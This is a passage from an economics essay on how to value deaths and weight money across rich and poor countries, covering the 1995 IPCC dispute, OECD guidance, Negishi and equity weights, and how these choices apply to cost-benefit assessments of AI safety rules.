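The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. For its second major report, a team that included the economists David Pearce, Sam Fankhauser and Richard Tol drafted a chapter on what climate change would cost. They valued deaths by willingness to pay. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the values ran from $1.5 million for people in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. Bressler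 and Heal give the ratio as 10 to 1.

The low values placed on the deaths of most of the world's people kept the damage total down. The team estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would do damage worth 1.5% to 2% of world output. Aubrey Meyer, of the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group, said that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%, so governments could conclude that it was cheaper to do little.

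India was the first to complain formally. In a letter of 24 March 1995 to other delegations, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the panel's cost-benefit methods "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to income. The full text is in the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three*. Nath also argued that developing countries had not caused the problem, yet the method made the damage to them look small.

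At a meeting in Geneva that July, India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors", according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Delegates vetoed a summary of the chapter and asked for one value for everyone, preferably the higher one. Some of the criticism came from rich countries. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, the British prime minister's chief adviser on the environment, thought the calculations "ludicrous".

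David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and told Fred Pearce that the dispute was about "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said a common value might be legitimate, but the panel had not asked for one. He added that averaging the values would change the overall conclusions very little, and that giving everyone the higher value had no scientific basis.

Governments approved the IPCC's new *Summary for Policymakers* in Montreal in October, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament. The summary states that there was "no consensus" on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It adds that valuing all lives at a global average could leave the total unchanged while attributing much more of it to developing countries, and that using the rich-country value for everyone would multiply the total several times.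 Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued lives equally. The published wording is milder, stating that equal valuation "may yield different" totals.

An example shows when David Pearce was right about averaging. In it, climate change kills 10 people in rich countries, where each death is valued at $1.5 million, and 90 in poor countries, where each is valued at $100,000. A fifth of the world's people live in the rich countries.

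| Value of each death | Total | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows income | $24 million | 38% |
| $0.24 million, the average for the people who die | $24 million | 90% |
| $0.38 million, the average for everyone alive | $38 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million, the rich-country value | $150 million | 90% |

Using an average value per life leaves the total unchanged only if the average is taken over the people who die. With an average for the whole population, the total rises by more than half here, because the poor make up a larger share of the dead than of the population. David Pearce later accepted that such choices matter. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1998), *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation*, found the damage estimates "quite sensitive" to them. The panel moved towards equal values. According to its fourth report, IPCC (2007), it had recommended in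 2001 that studies value lives using the world's average income, so as to treat all human beings as equal.

### Carrying a value from one country to another

Many poor countries have no studies of what their own people would pay for safety. Economists therefore start from a value measured elsewhere and adjust it for income:

VSL in country j = base VSL × (income of j ÷ base income)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. VSL is proportional to income if ε = 1, and every country has the base VSL if ε = 0. The table applies the formula to a country with a twentieth of American income, starting from an American VSL of $8.5 million.

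| ε | Value of a death in the poorer country | Deaths there that equal one American death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.9 million | 4.5 |
| 1 | $0.43 million | 20 |
| 1.5 | $0.10 million | 89 |

The highest value is twenty times the lowest, so uncertainty about ε matters as much here as the whole gap in income. If ε is above 1, poorer people would give up a smaller share of their income for the same cut in risk, which is plausible where food and rent take most of what people earn.

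The formula also has to use income at the time of the deaths. Meyer complained in 1995 that the chapter set its values as if poor countries would stay poor, while the panel forecast emissions on the assumption that they would grow. At ε = 1 and 4% growth a year, a value of $100,000 in 1995 becomes about $860,000 by 2050, much closer to the 1995 rich-country value of $1.5 million, though rich countries' values would grow too. Assessors of AI can make the same mistake. If they forecast that AI will double a country's incomes, and ε is 1, they should also double the value of later deaths there.

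### The OECD's 2025 guidance

The OECD's values come from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, and use estimates from 2009 to 2023. Some of the studies asked people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, and others inferred it from their behaviour. The OECD's analysts removed extreme outliers and gave more weight to precise estimates. The pooled average was $5.5 million, but the countries with studies are richer than the world as a whole. Adjusting for this lowered the global value to $2.7 million. The value for the OECD's member countries is $7.1 million.

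The link with income is rough. The values for the United States ($8.5 million) and the EU ($8.4 million) are nearly equal, but Americans have considerably higher incomes than Europeans, so at ε = 1 the two values should be much further apart. The OECD suggests that other differences between the studies, such as the kinds of risk they covered, probably explain this.

The OECD recommends valuing deaths differently across countries by default, with an income elasticity (ε) of 1. It also advises analysts to test an ε of 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries and 0.5 within the high-income group. The default values a death at $19.2 million in Luxembourg and about $240,000 in Tanzania, so one death in Luxembourg counts as much as 80 in Tanzania. The tests lower these values to $12.1 million for Luxembourg and about $127,000 for Tanzania.

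Many climate studies start from an American value, but the OECD recommends starting from the value for the smallest of its country groups that includes the country being studied. The choice of group can change the result even when ε stays the same. A country with a GDP of $13,485 per person would get a value of $1.7 million if placed in the high-income group and $1.1 million if placed in the poorer one. The OECD suggests a value in between. A good study from the country itself may be better than any of these transferred values.

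The OECD's guidance makes exceptions that allow a single value across countries. This may be more appropriate for a formal group of countries such as the EU, where each member typically has one vote. The OECD also says analysts could consider a single value for policies whose effects cross borders, including those on air pollution and climate change, though most climate studies still use different values for different countries. Many AI harms also cross borders, so an assessor can value the resulting deaths equally and still follow the OECD's guidance.

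### Three rules and the case for each

An assessor can adjust the value of a death for income, use one global average, or give everyone the rich-country value.

| Rule | An American death | A death in a country with a twentieth of US income |
|---|---|---|
| Income-adjusted, ε = 1 | $8.5 million | $0.43 million |
| Global average | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Rich-country value for everyone | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |

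The EPA used income-adjusted values in the carbon estimate that it drafted in 2022 and completed in 2023. Shimberg (2023), in *Intragenerational Equity in the Social Cost of Carbon*, traces this choice to the potential compensation test, which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers. The more appealing argument for adjusting for income, which Bressler and Heal set out using the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it respects people's own decisions. Making people pay more for safety than it is worth to them, as happens to some of the car buyers in Hemel's example, leaves them worse off by their own judgement. It also overrides their right to decide how to spend their money, which they may need for food or their children.

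Supporters of a global average argue that nobody's death should count for less because that person was poor. Shimberg also defends the average as the natural extension of the single value that American agencies use at home, and expects that a break with this practice could expose the EPA's figures to a challenge in court. The British Treasury also uses a single value, on grounds of equity.

Using a national average to value deaths within a country gives only limited support for using a global average, because income gaps between countries are much larger. Bressler and Heal calculate that New York's income per head is about twice Mississippi's, while Belgium's is 89 times that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The US average is fairly close to what most Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death, but a global average would be several times what people in the poorest countries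 would pay and less than a third of the US value.

Because of that last gap, a rule can pass when only Americans have standing and fail when everyone does. Imagine an AI safety rule that costs Americans $600 million and saves 100 Americans and 10 people abroad. If only Americans have standing, the benefit is $850 million, or $8.5 million per death prevented, and the rule passes. If everyone has standing and each death has the global average value of $2.7 million, the benefit falls to $297 million and the rule fails, even though it saves the same people and the assessment counts ten more of them. A supporter of the global average could reply that $2.7 million is the right figure when the whole world shares the cost. But here only Americans pay, and they value their own safety at the higher rate.

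The rich-country value avoids this problem, and many of the delegates in Geneva preferred it. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued for using $1.5 million everywhere. They thought harm should be measured by the compensation people would accept for it, which doesn't depend on how much money they have to spend. They also pointed out that consumption in rich countries had caused most of the damage.

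Their argument from compensation doesn't fully support an equal value. Someone living on $3,000 a year might well accept less than an American would for a small extra risk, because each dollar is worth more to them. The argument from responsibility is better, because a company that endangers people to make money has no obvious claim to a discount when its victims are poor. David Pearce was right that no study of willingness to pay supports using the rich-country value for everyone, but no such study supports using the American national average for poor Americans either. In both cases, officials choose equality for ethical reasons.

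Publishing unequal values can itself do harm. People who read that officials put a lower value on their lives may reasonably conclude that the officials care less about them, and may stop trusting cost-benefit analysis altogether. Hemel calls this an expressive harm, and the climate panel's experience supports the point. Assessors who need governments in poor countries to accept an assessment of AI have a practical reason to avoid unequal values, whatever they think of the theory.

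### Who pays for the safety

The main objection to valuing deaths at the same high rate in every country is that it makes poor people give up things they value more than the added safety. Bressler and Heal give the example of an aid organisation that is deciding whether to build roads in the Congo and values traffic deaths at the German rate, which is 87 times the Congolese rate. It would probably never build a road, although the Congolese might gladly accept the risk in return for access to a market.

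Suppose a health ministry in a country with a twentieth of American income uses an AI system to decide which patients need urgent care. Paying nurses to check every decision would cost $2 million for 100,000 patients, or $20 each, and would prevent one death among them. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $430,000, a patient would pay about $4 for that cut in risk.

If the patients pay through fees or taxes, each of them loses about $15.75 by their own valuation. Yet the programme easily passes at $8.5 million per death, which values each patient's reduction in risk at $85, and it still passes at the global average, which values it at $27. The mistake could also lead to more deaths. If the ministry can prevent deaths in other ways for $400,000 each, the same $2 million would prevent five deaths instead of one.

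If the foreign company that sells the system pays for the nurses, the objection no longer applies. Each patient gets protection worth $4.25 and pays nothing, so patients are better off if a high value leads officials to require the nurses. Sunstein likewise argues that the case for using people's own willingness to pay is strongest when they bear the whole cost and weaker when others bear most of it.

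Often the cost falls on both. By their own valuation, the people protected gain from a programme if:

their share of the cost < their VSL ÷ cost per death prevented

In the example, patients gain if they pay less than about 21% of the cost. For a programme that barely passes at $8.5 million per death, the limit is 5%.

The relevant payer is whoever bears the cost in the end. A company that has to hire nurses may pass the cost on to patients by raising the price of its system, or it may stop selling in the country, which would leave patients without the system. Assessors should estimate how much of the cost would fall on patients in these ways before they use a high value on the grounds that a foreign company is paying.

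### Which value to use for AI

People harmed by AI from abroad often get nothing in return. Suppose criminals use an American company's model to attack hospitals in a poor country where hardly anyone uses the model. A safeguard would cost the company $80 million and prevent 20 deaths there. Preventing those deaths is worth $8.5 million if values are adjusted for the country's income, $54 million at the global average value, and $170 million at the American value. The benefit exceeds the cost only at the American value.

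Respecting people's own trade-offs is not a reason to use the lowest figure here, because the 20 patients are not making a trade-off. Bressler and Heal make the same argument about people harmed by other countries' carbon dioxide emissions. The patients might prefer a share of the $80 million in cash, but nobody is offering it to them.

The best value for a harm of this kind is the one the responsible country uses for its own people. Officials would require the same safeguard at the same cost if the hospitals were in Ohio, and it costs no more when the victims live in a poorer country. Using a global average would treat the victims as equal to Americans only if the assessor also cut the value of American deaths to $2.7 million, which no American agency does.

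The same $8.5 million has to apply to deaths that an American rule causes abroad, for example by delaying the sale of a medical AI system to a clinic in Kenya. Using a Kenyan value only for those deaths would bias the result towards regulation.

A poor country that pays for its own AI safety programme should use its own value. A local study is the best source. Without one, the ministry can use the transfer formula and show the results with ε set to 1 and 1.5. It may also choose a higher value, since a government can decide to spend more on safety than surveys suggest people would. Foreign advisers have much less right to make that choice, because they won't pay for the programme.

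Which rule applies to a donor depends on where it can spend its money. If a donor pays for AI safety checks in a single country with money that would otherwise go to other projects there, the local value is appropriate, because the donor is choosing between things that the same people want. A donor that can spend its money anywhere should value deaths equally. In Sunstein's example, a poor person would pay $1 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a rich person would pay $100, but this difference is no reason for an international agency to protect the rich person first. If the budget is fixed and its only purpose is to save lives, the donor doesn't need a price, because any uniform value ranks the projects by the number of deaths they prevent.

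An assessment that uses both rules could value the same patient's death at $8.5 million when a foreign company's model causes it and at $0.43 million when the ministry decides whether to pay for nurses. The first figure concerns what others may impose on the patient and the second concerns what the patient would buy, so the assessor should report them on separate lines, with the number of deaths next to each. To give a single total, the assessor must also treat money consistently. If a dollar counts for more when a poor patient pays it, the assessor can value every death equally without making patients buy safety they don't want.

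## Adding up money without weights

After putting a dollar value on deaths, an assessor still has to decide whether to count a dollar the same for everyone, as is standard practice. Analysts defend this practice by arguing that the winners from a good policy could compensate the losers, that taxes redistribute income more efficiently than rules do, and that analysts should keep their own values out of the calculation. These arguments are all stronger within one country than between countries.

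### Winners who could pay the losers

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks introduced the potential compensation test in 1939 and 1940. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never make the payment. Suppose an AI translation system brings American companies $500 million and costs translators in poorer countries $200 million in wages. It passes, because the companies could pay the translators $200 million and keep $300 million. In practice, a policy passes when the unweighted sum of its gains and losses is positive.

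*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) cites the economist Amartya Sen's objection that such tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the companies pay, nobody loses and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, the fact that they could have paid doesn't help the translators.

Some defenders of unweighted sums argue that gains and losses even out over many policies. Bressler and Heal report the critics' answer that measuring benefits by willingness to pay repeatedly favours the rich. The defenders' argument is even weaker for AI policies that cross borders, because the few countries with leading developers will often be the ones that gain.

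Delivering compensation also costs money, as Hicks himself warned. Suppose a policy brings gains of $100 million and losses of $90 million, and 15% of any money spent on compensation goes on finding the losers and getting the money to them. Full compensation then costs about $106 million, more than the winners gained. Delivery costs are probably higher when the losers live in many countries.

The result can also depend on how the assessor converts currencies. Market exchange rates show how much of one currency buys another. Purchasing-power rates adjust for local prices, so that a converted euro buys the same goods everywhere. Bressler and Heal give the example of a policy that benefits Germany and harms the Democratic Republic of the Congo:

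| Unit | Germany | Congo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing-power euros | +1.00 million | −1.50 million | −0.50 million |
| Euros at market rates | +1.00 million | −0.83 million | +0.17 million |

The policy passes the compensation test even though its purchasing-power total is negative. Germany could send €0.9 million, which buys as much in the Congo as €1.62 million buys in Germany, and both countries would come out ahead. Climate economists usually project incomes at purchasing-power rates, so they can't defend their totals by appealing to potential compensation. But if Germany sends nothing, the purchasing-power figure better describes what the Congolese lose. It acts as a mild welfare weight, because it counts each market euro of their loss as 1.8 euros.

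### Taxes instead of rules

In *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, Hemel (2024) imagines a society of two people, one earning $100,000 and the other nothing. A 40% income tax pays for an equal grant to each. Raising the tax to 40.01% would bring in another $10 if the earner worked as much as before, but the earner works slightly less, so it brings in $8, or $4 for each person. The poorer person gains $4 and the earner is $6 worse off. The $2 difference is the deadweight loss, the resources that society loses because redistribution discourages people from earning.

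Hemel also imagines a rule for oil refineries that cleans the air and raises the price of petrol. It leaves the poorer person $2 better off and the earner $8 worse off, an unweighted total of −$6. The tax gives the poorer person twice as much and costs the earner less, so a government that can change the tax has good reason to reject the refinery rule. The rule would also cause some deadweight loss, because higher petrol prices reduce what extra earnings can buy.

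Defenders of unweighted sums argue that regulators can leave redistribution to legislators. If legislators have set taxes at the best level, a little more redistribution does about as much harm as good, so regulators can ignore it. If the level is wrong, legislators can adjust taxes to cancel whatever regulators redistribute. Critics reply that a divided legislature may do nothing, and that voters may accept redistribution through regulation but not through taxes.

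Neither version works between countries. No world tax authority exists, so nobody has set the best level of redistribution between Americans and the people of Niger. No legislature can restore that level after a rule changes it, either. Rich countries send aid, which Stanton counts as a modest form of redistribution, but they rarely send it to the people who lost from a particular policy.

Comparing a rule with cash transfers is still useful. Suppose an AI rule costs Americans $8 million and brings $2 million to people with one-twentieth the income. If the assessor weights by share of income, the benefit counts as $40 million and the rule passes. But sending the $8 million as cash could give the same people up to four times as much. An assessor should mention this alternative, though it justifies rejecting the rule only if the government would actually send the money.

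Hemel argues that anyone who gives poorer people's dollars more weight should also count the deadweight loss from people working less. Hemel makes an exception for rules whose benefits depend on something people can't change by earning more or less, such as their height. Living in a poor country is similar, so the deadweight loss matters less for benefits that go abroad. A Kenyan who gets a raise keeps the protection of an AI safeguard, so the safeguard gives nobody in Kenya a reason to work less. Americans might still work a little less if the cost to them rises with their income.

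### The weights hidden in the sum

The argument about values goes back to the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. In his view, economists therefore couldn't show that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But as Stanton points out, analysts who add up different people's dollars are comparing those people anyway. To see how, write the welfare of a society as:

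W = a₁ × U(c₁) + a₂ × U(c₂) + …

Here c is what a person consumes, U(c) is the welfare they get from it, and a is the weight on that welfare. One more dollar raises the person's welfare by U′(c), their marginal utility, so it raises the total by a × U′(c). For a dollar to count the same for everyone, this product must be the same for everyone. Setting it to one gives:

a = 1 ÷ U′(c)

This is the formula for the Negishi weights. If utility is logarithmic, U′(c) is 1/c, so the weight equals the person's consumption. The welfare of someone on $60,000 a year then counts 20 times as much as that of someone on $3,000, the same factor as in the earlier comparison by share of income. With an elasticity of marginal utility (η) of 1.5 instead of 1, the factor is 89.

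A defender of unweighted sums can avoid the unequal weights by assuming that a dollar does everyone the same amount of good, but Bressler and Heal note that the evidence is against this. The defender can also say that the sum measures only money, not welfare. That is consistent, but then a positive total is not enough to show that a policy makes the world better. Bressler and Heal conclude that the best way for analysts to minimize their value judgements is to use estimates of how fast marginal utility falls, because leaving the weights out doesn't remove the judgement.

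### Why climate modellers adopted Negishi weights

The weights are named after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that economists can find a market equilibrium by maximising a sum of utilities weighted in this way. Climate economists used them to keep their models from moving money from rich regions to poor ones. Many of these models look for the emission cuts that maximise the world's total welfare. If a model has several regions and weights everyone's welfare equally, such transfers raise the total until incomes are equal. Modellers thought this unrealistic. One team, quoted by Stanton, wrote that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

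Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, used the weights in RICE, one of the best-known of these models. They based the weights on the actual distribution of income, which they wrote they were not defending. Their first solution still had extremely large capital flows between regions, so they capped the flows. The caps made carbon permit prices differ between regions. They fixed this by recalculating the weights for every period, so that a dollar always counted the same in every region. In their data, China's income per head in 1990 was 2% of the American level. Because RICE used logarithmic utility, an American's welfare counted roughly 50 times as much as a Chinese person's.

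The efficient policy in RICE cut emissions where doing so cost the fewest dollars. For 2000, this meant cuts of 17% in China and about 7% in Japan. The UN climate convention asked rich countries to cut first, which Nordhaus and Yang said made no sense in terms of pure efficiency. They thought its only possible rationale was a very high weight on equity combined with a refusal to consider payments between countries. Both countries can gain from making cuts in China if Japan pays for them, but without such payments, the cheapest plan in dollars leaves much of the cost with people who have far less money.

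Stanton objects that most people who use the results of these models don't know about the weights. She also finds the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar for less in the future, when people will be richer, but not for more in regions that are poor today. In the RICE projections, American incomes roughly triple by 2100, so with logarithmic utility a dollar is then worth about a third as much to an American as in 1990. The modellers accept that discount. By the same reasoning, a dollar in China in 1990 was worth 50 times as much as one in the United States, but the weights cancel that difference.

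*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) reviews work showing that weights recalculated for every period distort the choice between saving and spending, so people in the model no longer save what their own preferences imply.

Nordhaus describes the method as a way to simulate markets, and wrote that the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable. This is a fair defence of using the method to predict what markets will do, but not of presenting the result as the best policy. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Stanton's work, argues that good policy should give everyone's utility equal weight even if global redistribution will never happen. Modellers can rule out transfers directly and keep the welfare weights equal.

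### What changes when the weights change

Lang did this with a later version of RICE that has 12 regions, an η of 1.5 and no transfers between regions. He first found the best carbon price with Negishi weights. He then gave everyone's welfare equal weight and found the best single world price, then the best price for each region. Prices are per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2022 dollars.

| Weights and prices | Carbon price in 2025 | Total emissions, compared with Negishi weights | Peak warming |
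|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | From $5 in Africa to $338 in the US | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

Changing the weights alone raises the world price by only about 15%. Most of the rise comes from Africa, which suffers the most damage relative to its economy and has the fastest-growing population. Under Negishi weights, an African's welfare counts about a seventieth as much as an American's. When Lang gave everyone except Africans equal weight, peak warming went back to 3.00°C.

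The effect is much larger when prices can differ. Rich regions then cut their emissions so much that the world total falls, even though the three poorest regions emit more. Polluting industries might move to where the price is low, but Lang thinks governments could prevent this with border charges or binding limits on emissions.

The weight on future people affects the price far more than the weights between regions do. When Lang lowered the yearly discount on future welfare from 1.5% to 0.1%, the price under Negishi weights rose from $25 to about $100. These figures come from a single model that leaves out uncertainty and assumes everyone in a region has the same income. A model with rich and poor people inside each region could give a different gap.

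Equal weights can make policy stricter or looser. Lang proves for two regions that they raise the single world price only if the poorer region would itself choose a higher price than the richer one. In a simplified example with logarithmic utility, equal weights raise the price by 16% if damage is twice as large a share of the poorer region's economy as of the richer one's, and lower it by 17% if the share is half as large. Under some further assumptions, the Negishi price is an average of the regions' preferred prices, weighted by the size of their economies, which Lang calls "one dollar, one vote". Equal weights on welfare give a result close to one person, one vote.

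The same reasoning applies to a shared AI safety rule. Weighting welfare equally favours a stricter rule if people in poorer countries would choose one, perhaps because they have few defences against AI-assisted theft, and a looser rule if they care more about getting cheap medical AI quickly.

### When an unweighted sum is good enough for AI

Assessors can safely add up plain dollars if the winners and losers have similar incomes. How similar depends on the size of the gains. A policy that passes without weights also passes with them if:

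gains ÷ losses > (winners' income ÷ losers' income)^η

With an η of 1, a policy whose winners earn $60,000 and whose losers earn $50,000 passes if the gains are more than 1.2 times the losses. The translation system's gains are 2.5 times its losses, so it would easily pass if its winners and losers had those incomes. But if the winners earn $60,000 and the translators $3,000, the gains would have to be more than 20 times the losses. If the winners are poorer than the losers, any policy that passes without weights also passes with them.

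This formula uses the incomes of the people affected, so national averages can mislead. The income gap between those who lose and those who gain may be wider when an AI system replaces call-centre workers and enriches shareholders in the same city than when it moves business from Germany to France.

Unweighted dollars are also enough if the winners actually compensate the losers. In 1991 a leaked World Bank memo, signed by its chief economist Lawrence Summers, argued for dumping toxic waste in the countries with the lowest wages, where the damage to health would cost least. Summers later said the memo was sarcastic. Bressler and Heal point out that even under this proposal, a poor country could refuse the waste or demand enough money to cover the harm. Countries harmed by other people's carbon emissions can do neither. If an AI developer pays a Kenyan hospital to try out a diagnostic system,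 the hospital can turn down the deal, although the patients who bear the risk should share in the payment. But if criminals use the developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital is offered no such deal.

When the income gap is large, compensation has to cover nearly all of the loss to make up for it. If the American companies pay the translators $50 million of the $200 million they lost, the companies still gain $450 million and the translators still lose $150 million. Counted by share of income, that remaining loss is equivalent to a $3 billion loss for the Americans. The companies would have to pay about $184 million, or 92% of the loss, to bring the weighted total up to zero.

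In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause as a way to share the gains from AI around the world. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. A company might sign because the promise costs it nothing unless it makes such profits. A binding contract would also be much better than a vague intention to share.

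The proposal doesn't provide the compensation that would justify an unweighted sum. One per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, and no company has ever made that much profit, so the translators could lose their work long before any payment came due. The amount would depend on the company's profits rather than anyone's losses, and the money would be for humanity in general. If a company gave away $100 billion in equal shares to everyone in the world, each person would receive about $12, which would replace very little of a translator's lost $3,000 income.

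A fund could meet the condition if it paid identifiable losers in proportion to their losses and soon after the losses occurred. Until a company or government has committed money to such a fund, an assessor should leave the payments out of the total. Once it has, the assessor can subtract the expected payments from both the winners' gains and the losers' losses, then weight what remains.

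## Giving a poorer person's dollar more weight

When winners and losers have very different incomes and nobody compensates the losers, an assessor can multiply each gain or loss by a number that depends on the income of the person who has it. Economists call this number an equity weight. The usual formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η

Someone with the reference income has a weight of one. The elasticity of marginal utility (η) sets how fast the weight rises as income falls. Halving someone's income doubles their weight if η is 1, and multiplies it by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, if η is 1.4.

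| Own income | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 | Weight at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the reference income | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Half | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| A twentieth | 20 | 66 | 400 |

The choice of η makes a modest difference within one country, where most incomes differ by at most a factor of a few, but it can change a weight twentyfold between countries.

### How economists estimate η

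Nobody can measure marginal utility directly, so economists mostly infer η from what people do with their own money, including their choices about risk. Suppose someone has an even chance of earning $30,000 or $90,000 next year, which is $60,000 on average. If the lowest certain income they would accept instead is $52,000, their η is 1. If it is $49,000, their η is about 1.4, and if it is $45,000, their η is 2. People who lose a lot of wellbeing when their income falls will accept a lower certain income to avoid the gamble.

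Another way to estimate η is from the return people need before they will save. Someone who expects to be richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside, because it will do them less good then. Researchers have also estimated η by comparing how happy people say they are with how much they earn.

Different methods give different estimates. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites one estimate of 1.3 and another of 1.5, the second pooled from several techniques. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), who study how equity weights affect the social cost of carbon, give 1 to 2 as the typical range, as do Ferranna and colleagues.

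Most of this evidence concerns one person who is richer or poorer at different times, or who might become richer or poorer. An assessor who uses it to compare an American with a Kenyan also assumes that both would get the same wellbeing from the same income.

### The values governments have used

The 2023 US circular set η at 1.4 and used the American median income as the reference. Its weights were optional, but an agency that used them had to apply them to every cost and benefit. The 2003 circular, now back in force, has no formula for such weights.

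Britain's weights are still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, bases them on an η of 1.3 and the national median income, adjusted for household size and make-up. Analysts who weight their estimates must also show the unweighted ones.

Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended equity weights for climate damage since 2007. Its handbook of environmental costs, *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (2026), values damage worldwide as if everyone had a German income. The explanation does not state η, but its example gives a country with a tenth of the income ten times the weight, which implies an η of 1. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 costs €990 if the welfare of future generations counts fully, and €345 if it counts for 1% less with each year into the future.

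| Source | η | Reference income | People abroad | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US circular of 2023 | 1.4 | US median | No specific instructions on weights | No longer in force |
| HM Treasury | 1.3 | UK median | Usually left out, except in aid projects | In force |
| Umweltbundesamt | 1, implied by its example | German average | Included for greenhouse gases | In force |

Of the three, only the German agency routinely weights harm across borders, so its practice is the closest official precedent for an assessment of AI. However, it gives harm to rich and poor people within Germany the same weight.

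The British government is also inconsistent about η. Its current discounting rules assume a value of 1, as HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* confirms, while its equity weights assume 1.3. The discount rate depends on η because people who will be richer in future will gain less from each pound:

discount rate = discount for delay and catastrophe + η × growth in consumption

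With 1.5% for delay and catastrophe, growth of 2% and an η of 1, the discount rate is 3.5%. An η of 1.3 would raise it to 4.1%, and £100 of benefit in 30 years would then count as £30 today instead of £36. A government can defend using one value of η for comparing people and another for discounting if it thinks inequality between people matters more than inequality between the present and the future, but it should give that reason.

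Analysts also have to find out who ends up with the money. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into another. If a faster railway raises rents, for instance, landlords take some of what their tenants gain. Similarly, an AI tool could cut farmers' costs in a poor country, but foreign buyers might then pay less for the crop and take some of the gain. An assessor who weighted the whole saving as if the farmers kept it would then overstate the benefit.

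### What the reference income changes

Suppose an AI rule imposes $10 million in costs on Americans with incomes of $60,000 a year and prevents $1 million in losses among people with incomes of $3,000. With an η of 1, each dollar of benefit counts 20 times as much as each dollar of cost, so the benefits outweigh the costs. The reference income only determines whose dollars the result is expressed in.

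| Reference income | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Correct total | Total if costs stay unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20 million | $10 million | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| $15,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | +$2.5 million | −$5 million |
| $3,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | +$0.5 million | −$9 million |

Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, compares choosing a reference income with choosing whether to measure a journey in miles or kilometres. The correct total here is positive whatever the reference income.

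The last column shows the error that results when an assessor weights the benefits but copies the costs unweighted from a company's accounts. The benefits and costs are then in different units, so subtracting one from the other is correct only in the first row, where the people who pay have the reference income and therefore a weight of one.

The mistake can also make a bad rule look good. If the people on $3,000 have to cover the $10 million cost themselves, they pay ten times what they gain. An assessor who uses an American reference income and leaves the cost unweighted will report a benefit of $20 million against a cost of $10 million.

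This matters most for figures that people reuse across assessments, such as a price per tonne of carbon or per AI incident. Umweltbundesamt's €990 is suitable for comparing with costs that fall on average Germans, and the agency tells users to adjust its values to local incomes before applying them in other countries.

### Weights and the value of a death

If the value of a statistical life (VSL) already varies with income, an equity weight pushes the value of a poorer person's death back up. Starting from the VSL at the reference income:

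weighted value of a death = reference VSL × (own income ÷ reference income)^ε × (reference income ÷ own income)^η

The two fractions are the same one turned upside down. If ε, the income elasticity of VSL, equals η, they cancel and every death has the same value. A poorer person will pay fewer dollars for safety, but each of those dollars is worth more to them, by exactly as much. If η and ε differ, a death at a twentieth of the reference income counts this many times as much as a death at the reference income:

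| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| η = 1.4 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| η = 2 | 89 | 20 | 4.5 |

With the American η of 1.4 and the OECD's default ε of 1, a poorer person's death counts 3.3 times as much as an American's. The weighting raises that person's VSL from $430,000 to about $28 million. Few people who object to valuing poor people's lives less than Americans' want to value them more than three times as much. An assessor who believes that all deaths are equally bad can set η equal to ε, or give every death the same value and apply the weights only to money.

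Ferranna and colleagues warned against applying equity weights to a uniform VSL. A uniform $8.5 million is already 20 times what people on a twentieth of American income would pay, and multiplying it by an equity weight of 66 would value each of their deaths at more than $560 million. Viscusi showed that, within the United States, weighting a uniform VSL of $12 million would value a death at $56 million in a household on $25,000 a year and at $320,000 in one on $1 million.

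The 2023 circular avoided this by telling agencies not to apply equity weights to deaths they had valued at the national average. It justified the exception by assuming that η and ε are equal. Viscusi objected that most labour-market studies find an ε well below 1.4. He is right that the evidence does not show the two to be equal, but officials can still decide to value all deaths equally for the reasons agencies had before anyone proposed equity weights.

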